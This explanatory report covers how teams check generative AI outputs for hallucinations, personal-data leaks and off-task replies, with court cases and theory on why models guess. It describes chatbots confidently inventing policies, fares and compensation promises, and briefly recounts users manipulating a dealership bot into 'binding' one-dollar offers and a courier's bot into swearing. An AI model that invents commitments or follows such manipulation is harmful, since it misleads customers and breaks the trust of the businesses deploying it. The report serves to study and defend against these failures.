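# Why engineering teams check the outputs of generative AI before users see them, and how well the checks work

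## What a verification layer is and which faults it is meant to catch

A verification layer is the set of checks that an engineering team applies to the output of a generative AI model. Some checks run before the user sees the text and can stop it, while others score it afterwards. Teams build these layers into products such as customer-service assistants and document summarisers because the large language models that generate the text produce fluent sentences whether or not the content is right, and nobody can list in advance every sentence they will write.

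### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the text so far. Software then picks one at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process. For example, a courier might ask a delivery firm's assistant what he earns if the restaurant is closed. After "You will receive", the model might give "half" a probability of 80% and "full" 5% (invented figures). About one courier in twenty would then read "full".

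Engineers can suppress most of this variation by setting the temperature, which controls how often the software picks less probable tokens, to zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that a large open model still produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". This happens because a server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which token ranks highest. Rewriting the arithmetic routines made all 1,000 texts identical but slowed the software. On a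 smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the new routines.

Even if the model always answered the same question the same way, the firm would still have a problem, because couriers word their questions differently. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions for each test task and found that some models were much more sensitive to the wording than others. They also note that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, offer no temperature setting to turn down.

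Ordinary software tests depend on each input having one right output, which the tester writes down and the computer compares with the actual result. For the courier's question, "You get half pay", "We pay 50% of the fee" and plain "Half" are all correct, but an exact comparison would fail two of them. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, call correctness here "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that a range of answers is acceptable and the range can depend on who is asking. A test may also pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed the system. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) proposes replacing the exact comparison with a measure of similar meaning, or with a second model that scores the answer. These looser tests can pass wrong answers, since a similarity measure may well rate "full pay" as close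 to "half pay".

Results from testing before launch also become outdated. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out that model suppliers update their models frequently, sometimes without a new version number, so a product's behavior can change while its own code stays the same. Teams therefore have a reason to check live outputs as well.

### Three faults in one reply

The delivery firm's help article gives a courier half pay when the restaurant is closed. The assistant's reply offers him full pay, includes the customer's phone number, and adds some advice on setting the wasted fuel against his tax. (The firm and the reply are invented.)

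The offer of full pay is a hallucination, a word commonly used either for a false statement or for one that the reference documents don't support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces both meanings through the research. Work on translation and summarisation used the word for text with no basis in the source, even if the text was true, and later work widened it to factual errors in general. In the paper's example of a conflict between the two meanings, a model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When someone asks where he lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no address, which is true but contradicts the passage. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) has a plainer example, in which the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the text.

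Liu and colleagues address this by requiring whoever judges an output to name the reference that counts as true and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. The output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. In the courier example, the reference is the help article, which takes precedence over other sources. If the firm raised the rate to full pay last week and nobody updated the article, the reply is now true but still unsupported. A groundedness check measures how far the supplied documents support an answer's claims, so it can be no more accurate than those documents. Here it would block the true reply and pass an incorrect reply of "half pay".

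Claims that the article doesn't address are harder to classify. If the reply added that the money arrives on Friday, summarisation researchers would call that an extrinsic hallucination (one that the source neither confirms nor contradicts), while Liu and colleagues would mark it as unknown and not count it. A team has to decide whether to count such claims as faults. The example check in OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (2024) gives any unsubstantiated claim a zero, which is strict but probably sensible where money is involved.

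The phone number is a personal data leak, meaning an output that reveals information about an identifiable person to someone not entitled to it. European law defines personal data broadly, as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", a definition quoted in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *What is personal data?*. EU member states want to keep that definition in a pending reform, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* in October 2026. Whether an output is a leak also depends on who is entitled to the data at the time. Half an hour earlier, when he still had the meal to deliver, the courier might have been entitled to the same number. Disclosure of sensitive information ranks second in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's 2026 list of risks, which also includes misinformation, according to SC Media's *OWASP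 updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

The tax tip is an off-prompt answer, an output that goes outside the task, topic, language, format or authority set by the product's instructions. The advice may be excellent, but the firm set up the assistant to explain the firm's delivery rules, and nobody there has checked its answers about tax. One sentence can also have two faults. If the instructions forbid commitments about money, the offer of full pay is off-prompt as well as unsupported.

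### The path of a request

Few organisations publish how their checks fit together. The British government's digital agency does so in its documents on GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions from official guidance. The courier's question would pass through much the same stages.

The courier's question first goes through an input check. According to the Government Digital Service's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, published in October 2025, the system searches each question for patterns typical of phone numbers, email addresses and payment cards. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user. A separate check, described in the developer documentation *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, looks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make the model ignore its instructions. A routing step then sorts questions by intent, so that a greeting or a request for advice gets its own kind of response.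 The courier's question is harmless and in scope, so it passes. None of these checks could have prevented the faults in the reply, because the phone number was not in the question.

In the next step, retrieval, the system searches the firm's documents for passages close in meaning to the question and finds the article on closed restaurants. Since the question concerns a particular job, it also fetches the order record, which includes the customer's number. Sathiesh Veera, an architect at AT&T, told Software Engineering Radio in August 2026 about the risk of a model retrieving every column of a table when the task needs one or two. He recommends giving the model a purpose-built copy of the data without the sensitive columns. The Government Digital Service does something similar with documents, excluding categories of page that are likely to contain personal data or are otherwise unsuited to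 a chatbot. This leaves about 100,000 of more than 700,000 pages. A model cannot copy out a number it never received, so this early filter is a strong defence against the leak.

In the generation step, the model receives the product's instructions, the article, the order record and the question, and samples a reply. Reference grounding means giving the model documents, telling it to answer only from them, and then checking that it did.

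That falls to the blocking checks, which run before the user sees anything:

- A check against the reference documents compares the claims in the reply with the article and should flag "full pay".
- An output filter for personal data should flag the phone number.
- A scope check compares the reply with the product's instructions and should flag the tax advice.

Any of the three may use automated grading, in which a second model marks the reply against written criteria. The output check in GOV.UK Chat uses such a model, which returns either a clean result or the numbers of the rules the answer broke. The published rules cover personal data, unwanted advice, language and tone. The team measures groundedness in evaluation, and *About GOV.UK Chat* asks users to double-check what they read. Having output guardrails therefore does not by itself mean that a system compares each answer with its sources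 before release.

*Output guardrails* (2024), a decision record by the agency's engineers, explains that adversarial testing had exposed problems they did not believe they could solve by rewording the prompt. It also weighs the delay and cost of extra model calls, which every blocking check imposes on every user, including the great majority whose answers are fine.

If all the checks pass, the system releases the reply. If one fails, the firm can edit the reply, which works for deleting the phone number but not "full pay", since removing those words leaves the courier with no answer. It can generate another reply, which may be right, though a sensible design caps the attempts. It can also hand the question to a person or release only part of the answer. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes giving partial answers where the guidance is incomplete, on the view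 that a partial answer, or none, is better than a misleading one.

Monitoring checks examine answers that have already been sent. GOV.UK Chat keeps questions and answers for 12 months, and automated monitoring flags possible problems for human review. At the courier's firm, monitoring might reveal after a week that the assistant has been offering full pay. The firm could then correct the instructions and write to the people affected. But monitoring cannot undo the disclosure of a phone number, which is a reason to have the personal-data filter block answers before they are sent, even if the other checks have to wait.

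### Counting what a check catches

Suppose the firm has people label 1,000 replies as faulty or sound and then runs a check over them (invented counts again).

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty replies | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound replies | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The catch rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of faulty replies that the check flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound replies that it wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are faulty, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Precision depends on how common faults are as well as on the check, so it can differ between products even when the other two rates are the same. A false alarm in monitoring wastes a reviewer's time, while one in a blocking check keeps a correct answer from a courier who needs it.

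Published figures need careful reading because sources differ on which outcome they count as "positive". OpenAI's example check, built on GPT-4o and tested on synthetic conversations, scored a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 1.00. Its code counts a sound answer that passed as a positive, so the recall means that the check raised no false alarms, and the precision means that about 3 in every 100 answers it passed were faulty. Neither figure gives the catch rate, which is the share of faulty answers that the check stopped. For a check that passed 97 sound and 3 faulty answers, the catch rate would be zero if the test set held only those 3 faulty answers, and 90% if it held 30.

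### Three things called trust

Teams often explain their checks by saying that they, or their users, do not trust the model. "Trust" can refer to at least three quantities, which can change independently.

One is measured reliability, a property of the system. Rabanser and colleagues divide it into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limited harm. They deliberately keep it separate from accuracy. To score the consistency of outcomes, they take the share of runs, *p*, in which the system succeeds at a task, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over tasks. An assistant that answers the courier correctly in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that is wrong every time scores 1, the maximum. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, they found that overall reliability improved only slightly while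 accuracy rose much faster. They add that a customer-service chatbot needs more reliability than a coding assistant because no person reviews its output before it takes effect.

Reported trust is how much people say they trust a system when a researcher asks. Questionnaires can measure it fairly well. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-item trust scale whose scores responded to changes in a system's trustworthiness and predicted people's intention to rely on it. The review warns that neither a high nor a low score shows that someone has good judgment.

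Reliance here means acting on an output without checking it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured it. People over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject right advice; reliance is appropriate when they can tell the two apart and act accordingly. Stated distrust is a poor guide to how people rely on AI. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students described AI systems as shallow and bad at mathematics but still used them heavily, one because there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning. A courier with a cold meal and no open support line is in a similar position.

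Different kinds of evidence cover different parts of this subject. Case reports establish that a fault reached someone and what harm it did, but not how often that happens. Theory shows what any check can achieve under stated assumptions, and audits measure how often particular models err on particular questions. Controlled tests measure catch rates and false alarm rates on labelled examples, which may be easier or harder than live traffic. Experiments with human reviewers show whether they notice faults the software missed. Engineering teams can describe the checks they actually run, though usually in a favourable light. Surveys record what developers say about trust, but do not show what they check.

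## Case reports of faulty outputs that reached users

Air Canada's chatbot made a real promise similar to the invented delivery firm's offer of full pay. It promised a discount that the airline's website ruled out. Because the dispute went to a tribunal, it is much better documented than most incidents, with a public record of what the chatbot said, how the airline defended itself and how much it had to pay.

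### Chatbots that misdescribed their own company

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, includes the chatbot's reply. According to the reply, customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the words "bereavement fares" in it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid about C$1,640 for two flights, applied for the reduction within a week and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. An employee eventually conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

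The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to think one part of the site was more accurate than another, or to check one against the other. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages.

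A groundedness check that compared the reply with the linked page should have found the contradiction. However, it is unclear whether a language model wrote the reply, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, notes that the decision leaves open whether the chatbot used AI at all. If an employee had typed the answer into a script, the error would be an ordinary editing mistake, though the airline would presumably still have had to pay.

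A German case from 2026 is better documented technically. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot of Aesthetify, a beauty clinic, whether the two doctors who run it were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes and offered an appointment. When asked which specialist title they held, it named "aesthetic medicine", a title that does not exist in Germany. Neither doctor has any specialist qualification. The judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, records that the clinic's web texts and FAQs contained no false statement about the doctors' qualifications. The clinic said its contractor had trained the chatbot only on those texts. If so, the chatbot gave an unsupported answer despite having correct reference documents, and nothing checked the answer against them before a visitor read it.

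After a consumer association sent a warning letter, the clinic switched the chatbot off. It then added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word *Facharzt* (medical specialist), and an output filter that suppresses the word. The repair is crude because the clinic had also advertised some current and former employees as specialists, and a patient who asks about one of them may no longer get a straight answer. But it stopped the false claims, and the court took the ease of the repair as evidence that the clinic had controlled the chatbot all along.

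On 12 May 2026 the court prohibited the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for any future culpable breach, and ordered the clinic to pay €260 for the warning letter and the costs of the case. The clinic had argued that the software acted autonomously and that the public knows AI makes mistakes. According to the law firm Härting, the judges held that the answers were the clinic's own conduct, because an AI is not a "third party" whose conduct the clinic merely failed to prevent. The judges allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

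DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests, based on the two decisions, that courts may in effect hold companies strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers. The Canadian decision doesn't go quite that far, because it depended on whether the airline had taken reasonable care. Air Canada offered no evidence of any checks, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether good checks would have been a defence. Checks would probably matter less under the Hamm court's reasoning, which treats a chatbot's output as the company's own statement. DLA Piper knew of no similar US decision by June 2026, though a 2025 California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm".

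A German regional court has since applied similar reasoning to search. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Bastian, 2026, The Decoder) reports that Google's AI-generated overviews had wrongly linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the overviews as Google's own content and rejected the argument that users were responsible for checking them. It ordered Google to stop spreading the claims and to pay 80% of the legal costs. Google said it would appeal.

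The main harm to Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, was the loss of customers. In April 2025 some users found that the program logged them out when they switched between computers. One wrote to customer support and got an email from a bot called "Sam", which eWeek quotes as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature". The policy did not exist. Fortune reported a wave of cancellations as the story spread among developers. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, co-founder Michael Truell apologised and traced the logouts to a bug in how the software managed sessions. The company also said it would label AI-written support emails from then on.

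This error would be harder to catch than Air Canada's. The airline had a page that contradicted its chatbot, but a company has no reason to publish a page denying a policy that nobody has proposed. To stop Sam's email, a check would have to reject unsubstantiated claims as well as contradicted ones, as OpenAI's example does.

### Errors in documents that people signed

In July 2025, the accountancy and consulting firm Deloitte gave Australia's employment department a report on the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune that it cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. The department learned of the problem from outside. In an email, its deputy secretary, Rishniw, passed on an enquiry from a journalist whom a welfare academic had contacted, and asked Deloitte to respond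 by the end of the day.

Deloitte refunded a little over A$97,000 on a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive, and issued a corrected report. The department said the substance of the review still stood. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), a letter to the head of the department, chief executive Joanne Gorton accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". A search for each cited paper would have exposed the invented ones in minutes. The letter does not mention AI, and it describes the remedy only as "appropriate actions" under internal policies.

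In October 2025 West Midlands Police wrote a report for the local safety advisory group, which was considering whether supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match in Birmingham. The report listed a November 2023 match against West Ham United as the club's most recent in Britain, but that match never took place. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter to the Home Secretary, the chief inspector of constabulary recounts how his team traced the error (Cooke, 2026). The force's chief constable told the inspectors, and later a parliamentary committee, that nobody had used AI to prepare the report. But another interviewee said that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

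Some of the material in the report had not passed through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing the report. Cooke concluded that the force had not properly validated what it relied on. He listed seven other inaccuracies, none of which he attributed to AI. For instance, the report put 5,000 Dutch officers on duty at an earlier match in Amsterdam, but the Dutch police gave the figure as 1,200. Cooke blamed confirmation bias for the report's overall slant. An officer who already expected trouble had little reason to question another alarming detail, whatever its source.

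OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, overstates the role of the invented match by presenting the ban as a result of the false report. By Cooke's chronology, on 16 October the advisory group had already recommended giving the visiting club no tickets. The report with the invented match followed on 24 October, when the group was due to reconsider the question. The monitor marks its summary as AI-generated, and also records that the force apologised and suspended the tool.

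### Chatbots that left their task

Users provoked the best-known off-prompt answers. In December 2023, a man told the chatbot on a California Chevrolet dealership's website to agree with everything he wrote and to call each reply a legally binding offer. He then bid one dollar for a large new car, and the chatbot accepted. The dealership took the chatbot down and did not sell him the car. A month later, a customer of the parcel company DPD who couldn't get help with a missing parcel persuaded its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the service.

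Both companies were embarrassed but lost little else. A scope check on the output would easily have caught the poem, since a parcel company's chatbot has no reason to write verse. The Chevrolet reply would have been harder to catch, because prices and offers are a car dealer's business, even though the chatbot had no authority to make an offer.

A Chinese case raised the same question of authority, but this user had not tried to trick the system. Sixth Tone reports that a man surnamed Liang asked an AI system about a university in June 2025. The system invented a campus and repeatedly said it existed. When Liang produced evidence, the system replied that it would compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, it promised him 100,000 yuan, about $14,400. Liang sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan. The court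 dismissed the claim in January 2026, partly because an AI lacks the legal standing of a person, and neither side appealed.

Liang therefore received no compensation for the error, while Moffatt recovered most of his loss. The two cases were decided under different law, and Gowling WLG describes the Chinese courts' approach as based on fault and "pragmatic on accuracy". The facts also differed. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own fares to a paying customer. Liang asked about a university unconnected to the developer, and a developer can't hold reference documents on every subject its users might raise. A company that deploys a chatbot to explain its own products has a stronger duty to check its answers and can do so more easily.

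### False statements about a private person

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge, asked ChatGPT who he was. The reply described a man from Trondheim who had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but Holmen does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and the age gap between the two boys in the story was close to a real one in his family. The privacy organisation noyb (2025) described the case in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority. noyb argues that OpenAI broke the rule in European law that personal data must be accurate, and asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and change the model, and to consider a fine.

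Holmen first complained to OpenAI and, according to noyb, got a template answer. The false story later stopped appearing. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* relays noyb's explanation that ChatGPT can now search the web instead of relying only on its training. The article also recalls an earlier complaint about a wrong date of birth, in which OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data and could only block certain prompts. The model may still repeat an error in response to a prompt that nobody thought to block. Holmen's complaint was still pending in late 2026, and no regulator had decided whether OpenAI broke the law. According to noyb's case page, the Irish authority now leads the case.

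The reply about Holmen mixed a hallucination with real details, but an output filter that searches for phone numbers and email addresses would have found nothing to flag. A filter that recognised names could have flagged the reply, but it would also flag every correct answer about a politician or a footballer. Until the product added web search, a groundedness check had no documents to compare replies against.

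Data can also leak from an AI product without any fault in the model's text. In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because a bug in a software library had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and had exposed some subscribers' payment details. An output filter could not have helped, because the model had written nothing wrong and the software had delivered stored data to the wrong account. In the West Midlands leak, officers failed to redact sensitive intelligence from the report, and someone then passed it to the press. Incident lists may file all of these under AI and privacy, but only Holmen's case bears on whether to check what a model writes.

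### Court filings and the missing denominator

Courts keep the fullest public record of hallucinations. The problem became famous through *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which two lawyers opposed a motion by citing at least six judicial decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned them, they submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had defended the fake decisions instead of withdrawing them. Asking a model to confirm its own output is a very weak check, and in this case it made matters worse.

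Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, has collected court cases involving AI hallucinations since April 2025. His database held 2,334 of them by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) requires that a court has found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though he makes some exceptions at his discretion.

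Many entries in the database don't record a lawyer being punished. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October, when it had 2,184 entries. Of the 1,492 US entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. Most of the lawyers' entries don't identify the AI tool. Among those that do, ChatGPT is the most common, but some list products sold specifically for legal research, which researchers have also audited directly.

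Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin credits better models for most of the decline. That is plausible, but the latest counts may still rise, because courts rule some time after a filing and he adds decisions as he learns of them. Lawyers may also have become more careful, or courts may have stopped remarking on a familiar mistake. Some courts have also changed their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a Florida amendment from May 2026 that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist. Vaquill notes that a federal appeals court considered a certification rule for AI but declined to adopt it.

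None of these figures is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. If there were 23,340, the 2,334 cases would mean one in ten had caused trouble; if there were 23 million, about one in ten thousand. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". Lee (2026) takes the opposite view in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, a barrister's list of confirmed and suspected British incidents. Lee had expected better technology to make the problem insignificant by now and writes that he "was proved wrong". Both men know their cases in detail, but deciding between their views would require knowing the total number of filings prepared with AI.

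Lee attributes 64% of his entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or their teams. He warns that these shares do not show which group makes more mistakes. A lawyer may catch an invented case before filing, and it then never enters a list. Faults that a company's checks stop are missing from such lists for the same reason.

Reported cases are even less representative outside the courts. In litigation, an opponent has a motive to look up each citation, and the judge often publishes the result. A customer using a chatbot usually has neither the motive nor the means to check its answers. Moffatt discovered the error because the airline refused the refund, and he could prove it because he had kept a screenshot. If the chatbot had wrongly told him that no discount existed, he might have paid the full fare and never known. Funny or outrageous replies spread quickly, which is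 why people still remember DPD's poem, but a slightly wrong date or fee may mislead many customers without anyone writing about it.

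## What theory says about errors and about checking for them

Incident lists don't show how often language models err. By making simplifying assumptions, theorists can calculate which errors training should produce and what a check can catch.

### Why a model trained on true text still produces false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace false statements to two stages of training. Pretraining produces a base model by training it to predict the text of a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to answer questions, follow instructions and avoid falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes a model towards some false statements even if every document is true, and that developers then score models in a way that rewards guessing.

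The argument about pretraining compares writing a valid statement with recognising one. Divide all plausible texts into valid ones (V) and errors (E). Then set a classification test in which half the examples are valid texts from the training data and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. It counts a text as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

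generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it classifies as valid and the probability those texts have in the training data.

The factor of two comes from the half-and-half mixture. A false text that the model rates above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The other kind of misclassification is a true text rated below the threshold. A well-calibrated model gives the low-rated texts, taken together, as much probability as they have in the training data. The true ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the rest goes to false texts.

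The correction terms can be small, as they are for birthdays. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about half a percentage point. If a model misclassified 10% of birthday statements and δ were one percentage point (both figures are invented), the model would give a false birthday at least 18% of the time.

Misclassification is high where the facts follow no pattern. A model can learn the regularities of spelling from examples, but nothing about a person's name reveals their date of birth. For such facts, the paper derives a simpler bound, which is that the base model's hallucination rate should be at least the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings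 are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is of a new species is also about a fifth. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had an earlier version of the bound, without prompts or "I don't know" answers.

This bound also has correction terms, and one of them, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, depends on the number of training examples N. With a million examples, this term lowers the 20% by 12 percentage points, but with a billion it lowers it by only half a point. The rule of thumb is therefore sound only for very large training sets, such as those developers use.

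The delivery firm's half-pay rule is such a fact. It appears in only one help article, which the training data may contain once or not at all, so the firm has good reason to give the model the article along with each question.

The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors and that every text is either valid or invalid. Errors in the training data should only increase the model's error rate. A more important limit for product teams is that the bound constrains only calibrated models, which base models tend to be and post-trained models often are not. The theorem also does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else.

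Some errors have other causes. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered either 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, probably because it processes text in tokens rather than letters. Invented references are harder to explain with the theory. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the paper in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They note that other documents usually mention a publication many times, so few references should be one-off facts. They suggest that the cause is that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. The same may be true of the fake citations in court filings, since lawyers tend to cite decisions that others have cited before.

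### Why scoring rewards guessing, and a proposed remedy

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine score this way, while the tenth gives "I don't know" partial credit at best. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and finished models, so models still tend to guess after post-training.

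The Nature version gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and hardly ever declined. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. If a correct answer added one point and a wrong answer subtracted one, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini −56.2.

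Kalai and colleagues propose adding a penalty for wrong answers to existing benchmarks and stating it in each question, along with a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

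At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 version misprints this as 2). A model that is 80% likely to be right would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, so it should answer. At 60%, it would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9.

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple check on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to see whether scoring that penalizes errors would change which methods developers adopt. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. Under ordinary scoring the check looked harmful. It lowered GPT-5's accuracy, for example, from 49% to 42%. With a one-point penalty for errors, the check raised GPT-5's score on the same answers from 0.05 to 0.28. When the prompt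 stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that never answered would have scored higher.

That result suggests that stating a threshold does not make a model follow it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of small open models. At *t* = 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point. Even when Moon gave the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers, they barely responded to the threshold.

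The four larger models in the Nature test did abstain more as the threshold rose, so size or newer training may help. A team can also apply the threshold in ordinary software, by estimating the probability that each answer is right and blocking those below *t*. Moon found that this guaranteed fewer answers at higher thresholds, but that how well it worked depended on the questions used to calibrate the estimate. When the estimate was calibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied to another, the method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than the plain "I abstain" line. The delivery firm would have to calibrate on couriers' questions.

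Another objection is that many errors are not guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models can reproduce common human misconceptions, and that systematic errors can escape checks that look for disagreement between repeated answers. Kalai and colleagues accept that models copy errors from their training data and treat this as a separate cause. But these errors limit the remedy, because a penalty for wrong answers cannot make a model decline to answer when its estimated confidence is wrongly high.

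They also concede that real users rarely state a threshold, and that their scheme treats all wrong answers as equally bad. A wrong load limit for a lift matters more than a wrong expansion of an acronym. Training experiments give some support to the idea that abstaining is a separate skill. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models with only 4 billion parameters can match much larger ones in how well their confidence tracks their accuracy, even though the smaller models know far fewer facts.

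### When checking is easier than writing

Engineers often justify a second-model check by saying that it is easier to verify an answer than to produce one, as the food-delivery company DoorDash does for its own checks. *The Future of Facts* (2026) connects this long-standing intuition to the finding in psychology that people recognise things more easily than they recall them, and to the distinction in computer science between finding a solution and checking one. The courier's assistant has to find the relevant rule, apply it to his case and phrase a reply, while a checker can answer yes or no to the narrow question of whether the help article supports "full pay".

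Kalai's inequality supports the same conclusion, since it implies that the generation error rate is at least about twice the classification error rate. It does not guarantee that the classifier will be accurate, however. If the training data never mention a person's birthday, the classifier does little better than chance at judging whether a stated date is right, and a second model with the same gap in its knowledge would do no better. The answer to the courier's question is easy to check because the help article supplies the missing fact.

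The experimental evidence is mixed, which fits this. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models checked their own solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems, step by step. Every model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. A checker that approved every step would score exactly the share of steps written correctly, so the result shows only that the models did better than approving everything.

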